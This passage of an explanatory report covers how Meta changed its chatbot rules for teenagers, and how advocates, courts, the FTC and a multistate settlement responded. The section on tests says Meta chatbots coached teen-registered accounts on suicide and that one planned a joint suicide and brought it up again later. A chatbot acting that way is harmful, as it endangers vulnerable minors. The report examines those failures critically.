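| September 2025 | Contractors' guidelines barred romantic role-play with any minor. | Graders now had a written reason to reject a flirtatious reply. |
| October 2025 | The 13+ setting applied to AI chats by default. | The teenager could not loosen the setting without the parent. |
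| Early 2026 | Meta withdrew AI characters from teenagers. | Only the assistant remained, and it was still supposed to refuse. |
| April 2026 | Parents could see topics from the past week. | The parent might see "Relationships", but not the attempt itself. |
| July 2026 | Limited Content covered Meta AI, and self-harm alerts began. | The parent could make the assistant stricter. Romance alone would not trigger an alert. |
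| October 2026 | Supervision covered the Meta AI app. | Moving to the separate app no longer hid the topic. |

Teenagers in New Mexico would have a further protection. The state's attorney general told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the office had secured a direct ban in court on romantic chatbot interactions with minors.

If the same teenager had instead entered an adult birthday and age prediction had failed to detect the false age, the chatbot would have treated the teenager as an adult, and Meta still allowed romantic role-play for adults.

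## Did critics, testers and regulators find the changes sufficient?

Children's advocacy groups were mostly sceptical of Meta's changes, and in August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to prevent romantic chatbot conversations with minors. The most alarming tests took place before Meta retrained its chatbots, so they are better evidence of what was wrong in 2025 than of whether the changes worked.

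### Advocates and experts

Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology for children, distrusted Meta's motives. When Meta announced the PG-13 setting on 14 October 2025, Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, said the company was trying to forestall legislation and reassure worried parents, according to Ortutay. The setting also covered AI chats, but Golin spoke three days before Meta announced its parental controls for chatbots.

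By then, Meta had begun supporting two California super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. The groups aimed to block or alter bills on AI and on social media's effects on young people. This makes Golin's reading plausible, but it doesn't show that Meta's controls were ineffective.

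*Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* (Magid, 2025) took a more favourable view. Larry Magid, who runs the internet safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, disclosed in the article that the group advises Meta and has received money from it. OpenAI and Character.AI, which also make chatbots, have funded ConnectSafely too. Magid warned against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is. He argued that most young people have good experiences with chatbots, so parents should go by what they see in their own child and not by news stories about rare cases.

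Magid also wrote that he was not aware of any tragic outcomes from Meta's AI, although Reuters had reported Thongbue Wongbandue's death ten weeks earlier. Magid may have been thinking only of teenagers, since his other examples were lawsuits over teenage suicides.

His argument about rarity has some support from a study he cited of nearly a thousand people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. It found that emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare, although heavier use went with more loneliness and dependence in a small group. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had already argued that even if only a tenth of users are vulnerable, that could be tens of millions of people, and that illness, ageing or a personal crisis can make someone newly vulnerable. Rarity is a better reason to avoid alarming parents than to leave the matter to them, because a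 chatbot's refusal to flirt with minors has very little effect on the untroubled majority.

*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) collected reactions from nine experts, including Joshi. They wrote before Meta announced its new limits for teenagers, so they could say what changes they wanted but not judge Meta's. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted lawmakers to ban AI companions for minors and to require crisis systems that connect users to human professionals. Meta's January 2026 pause gave him much of the ban he wanted, but it was voluntary. The July 2026 self-harm alerts fell short of the crisis systems he wanted because they go to a parent rather than a professional.

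Robert Mahari, of Stanford University's Codex Center, feared that adults would be left with few safeguards if policymakers put most of their effort into age limits. He pointed out that Wongbandue was an adult, and that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to a companion with no needs of its own. Meta's later changes support his concern, since nearly all of them apply only to users it identifies as teenagers.

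The experts disagreed about what would help adults. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, wanted chatbots to remind users firmly and often that they are not real. Mahari doubted that a one-line disclaimer would help much, since most users already know they are talking to software and the chatbot may contradict the disclaimer. Wongbandue's case lends some support to both views. He kept asking whether the chatbot was real, so an honest reminder might have helped him, but the notice on his screen had not. Mahari thought the law should require responsible design, because it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused real-world harm. He also suggested intervening when someone spends an unusually long time with a companion.

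### The main objections

One complaint was that Meta acted only after outsiders caught it. Markey (2025) told Zuckerberg in a letter of 8 September 2025 that Meta had used the Standards internally and revised them only when Reuters made them public. Meta deleted the passages shortly before publication, after Reuters sent it questions, but this hardly weakens his point. The kissing limit of April 2025 also followed tests by The Wall Street Journal.

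Rules written under pressure can still be good, but there may be other failures that nobody has exposed yet. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Hendrix that the public can't rely on a news story every time a company releases a harmful system. He wanted the law to make companies publish the results of their internal tests for harm to children. Meta presented its changes as part of a continuing effort. Its spokesperson said in August 2025 that the company was "continually learning" how young people use these tools and strengthening its protections accordingly.

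Another objection was that Meta's approach leaves too much of the work to parents. Gioino reported that Fairplay criticized the August 2026 settlement with the states for focusing too much on parents' tools and doing too little to restrict harmful features. The same objection could be made to topic insights, which don't help teenagers whose parents have never set up supervision. It applies less to the ban on romantic role-play and the pause on AI characters, which require nothing of parents. Magid saw the parents' role as an advantage because families want different things.

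Parents still can't turn off Meta AI, which Meta defends as an educational tool. Magid described this arrangement without objecting to it. Markey wanted Meta to bar minors from all its chatbots, including Meta AI, until it could show that the chatbots were safe. Meta has instead kept the assistant available while it improves the safeguards.

That demonstration would be hard for anyone outside Meta to check. Markey asked for a copy of the Standards and for updated examples of acceptable replies to minors who raise inappropriate subjects. An excerpt from the contractors' guidelines, leaked in September 2025, partly met the second request, but outsiders still had no full set of rules to test the chatbots against.

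### What the tests showed

In August 2025 The Washington Post reported on Common Sense Media's assessment of Meta AI. The chatbots had coached accounts registered to teenagers on suicide, according to MediaPost. One chatbot planned a joint suicide and brought it up again in later conversations.

The chatbot's return to the subject of suicide may be the most worrying detail. A simple safeguard that refuses dangerous requests from users would not necessarily stop a chatbot from raising the subject itself. The retraining that Meta announced on 29 August affects the chatbot's own replies, so it is aimed at this problem. Meta planned to introduce the change over several weeks for teen accounts in English-speaking countries, so teenagers elsewhere would have to wait.

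Tests like these can show that a failure is possible, but they measure its frequency poorly because the testers were trying to provoke failures. Meta had already complained that The Wall Street Journal's tests did not resemble ordinary use. But even uncommon failures matter a great deal when they involve suicide. The tests also came before the retraining, so judging whether it worked would require sending the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts to the retrained chatbots.

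In New Mexico's lawsuit, Brian Levine, an expert on the online exploitation of children, testified on 7 May 2026 that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and explained the dangers to users under 18. He testified more than eight months after Meta announced the retraining, but the judge's one-sentence summary does not date his examples, which may be older than the changes.

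### Congress, the states and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry concerned who had approved the original rules, while Markey focused more on whether minors should use the chatbots at all. He first asked Meta to keep minors off them in September 2023, warning that the company was rushing out a product without considering the consequences for young people. Two years later, he wrote that Meta had disregarded that request and ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users. He concluded that Meta was either hiding such research or not doing it.

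Meta had answered Markey on one point in 2023. Kevin Martin, a vice president, confirmed in a letter that Meta used teenagers' conversations to train its AI, and argued that it needed data from both teenagers and adults because the features appealed to both. Zuckerberg had suggested that AI could act as a therapist for people without one, but Markey objected that no legitimate therapist would treat a client's disclosures this way. He asked Meta to stop training on young users' data and to reply to all his questions by 29 September 2025.

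In an open letter in August 2025, state attorneys general told AI companies, "You will be held accountable for your decisions," according to *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. They admitted that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had been too slow, and said they had learned from it. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, demanded immediate and effective safeguards.

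In September, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers. The agency uses such orders to gather information for a study, and they don't imply that a company has broken the law.

### The New Mexico verdict and ruling

New Mexico's case against Meta went to trial in two parts. In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jury had to count the people under 18 who used Meta's platform but would have stayed away if they had been properly informed of its risks. The verdict was therefore about what Meta told the public, not about its new chatbot rules. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers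 online, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

The second part did deal with chatbots. After a non-jury trial in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for young people in the state.

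The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) discusses chatbots in only a few paragraphs, but it bluntly criticizes Meta there. Meta had spent much of the case presenting evidence that teenagers often get around its safety tools. Yet when the subject was chatbots, the judge wrote, Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He considered it entirely predictable that teenagers and others would use them mischievously or maliciously.

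The judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. This is stricter than Meta's August 2025 announcement, which covered only "potentially inappropriate" romance and promised only to train the chatbots to avoid it, without guaranteeing that they would. The judge did not say how Meta should prevent these interactions or how many failures would count as a breach. No chatbot maker can guarantee that a model will never produce a forbidden reply.

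The order also covers adults who use a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with a minor. This addresses the grooming scenario that had worried the attorneys general in May 2025. If "discuss" is read literally, though, the order might stop adults from talking to Meta AI about abuse they suffered as children. Meta's guidelines for contractors had allowed preventive and academic conversations about exploitation, but the judge's three paragraphs on chatbots contain no such exception.

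Elsewhere in the ruling he avoided interfering with content. For example, he declined to ban endless scrolling, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He mentions neither in his paragraphs on chatbots. He may have thought that neither applies to words that Meta's own software produces, but the company could argue otherwise on appeal.

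The judge did find that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit, and he adopted many of its proposals. He called its plan for checking ages "far from ideal or sufficient" but accepted it because federal privacy law limits the data a company may collect from children under 13. The minimum standards in the ruling must stay in place for five years unless the state or the court agrees to weaken them. The chatbot order does not require Meta to keep AI characters away from teenagers or to let parents turn off the assistant.

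The order also applies only in New Mexico, where Meta's own figures showed about 195,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. Biedscheid excluded WhatsApp from his orders because it does not recommend strangers or content to young people. That reasoning addresses the risk of predators finding children, but it has little to do with chatbots, since a teenager can open Meta AI in WhatsApp without any recommendation.

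Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. It told the broadcaster that it worked hard to keep people safe and had been open about the difficulties. In April, after the jury's verdict, it had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico.

PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing them. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, told News From The States that an appeal could take "months, if not years". The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Otherwise Meta must file a progress report with the court every June and December, starting by 31 December 2026. These reports would give outsiders a regular account of how Meta is enforcing a chatbot rule, though Meta would write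 them itself.

### The multistate settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a separate lawsuit with 51 attorneys general, who had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to young people and misleading the public about the risks. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and denied liability. A federal judge approved the consent judgment the same day.

The settlement covers feeds, time limits and account features, and its announced terms include no rule on what a chatbot may say to a teenager. The closest term is a promise to maintain and improve "existing teen content safety measures", according to the California Attorney General's summary, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That promise might extend to the 13+ setting and so to AI replies, but the summary mentions neither. Torrez, whose state was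 not part of the deal, told Gioino that he had hoped it would include New Mexico's ban on romantic chatbot interactions, but he still called it real progress. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said he was proud of the agreement and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

The settlement could help indirectly because it sets standards for age checks, which Meta's chatbot rules for teenagers depend on. Meta has a year to introduce checks that limit how many teenagers it mistakes for adults. Methods bought from other companies may misclassify at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17, according to PPC Land. Meta's own methods may misclassify up to 7% and 14% at first, then 5% and 10% after two years. An accredited outside tester must check the methods every year. Even if Meta meets the final limits, up to one in ten 16- and 17-year-olds could still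 get the adult chatbots.

An independent auditor will also monitor Meta's compliance with the settlement. The announced terms cover measures such as time limits and age detection, so a good result would be little evidence of how the chatbots answer teenagers.

The states may return to the subject of AI chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). The agreement also preserves claims from state investigations listed in a letter from his office, but the parties did not attach that letter to the judgment. In New Mexico, Torrez was already drafting a bill to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.
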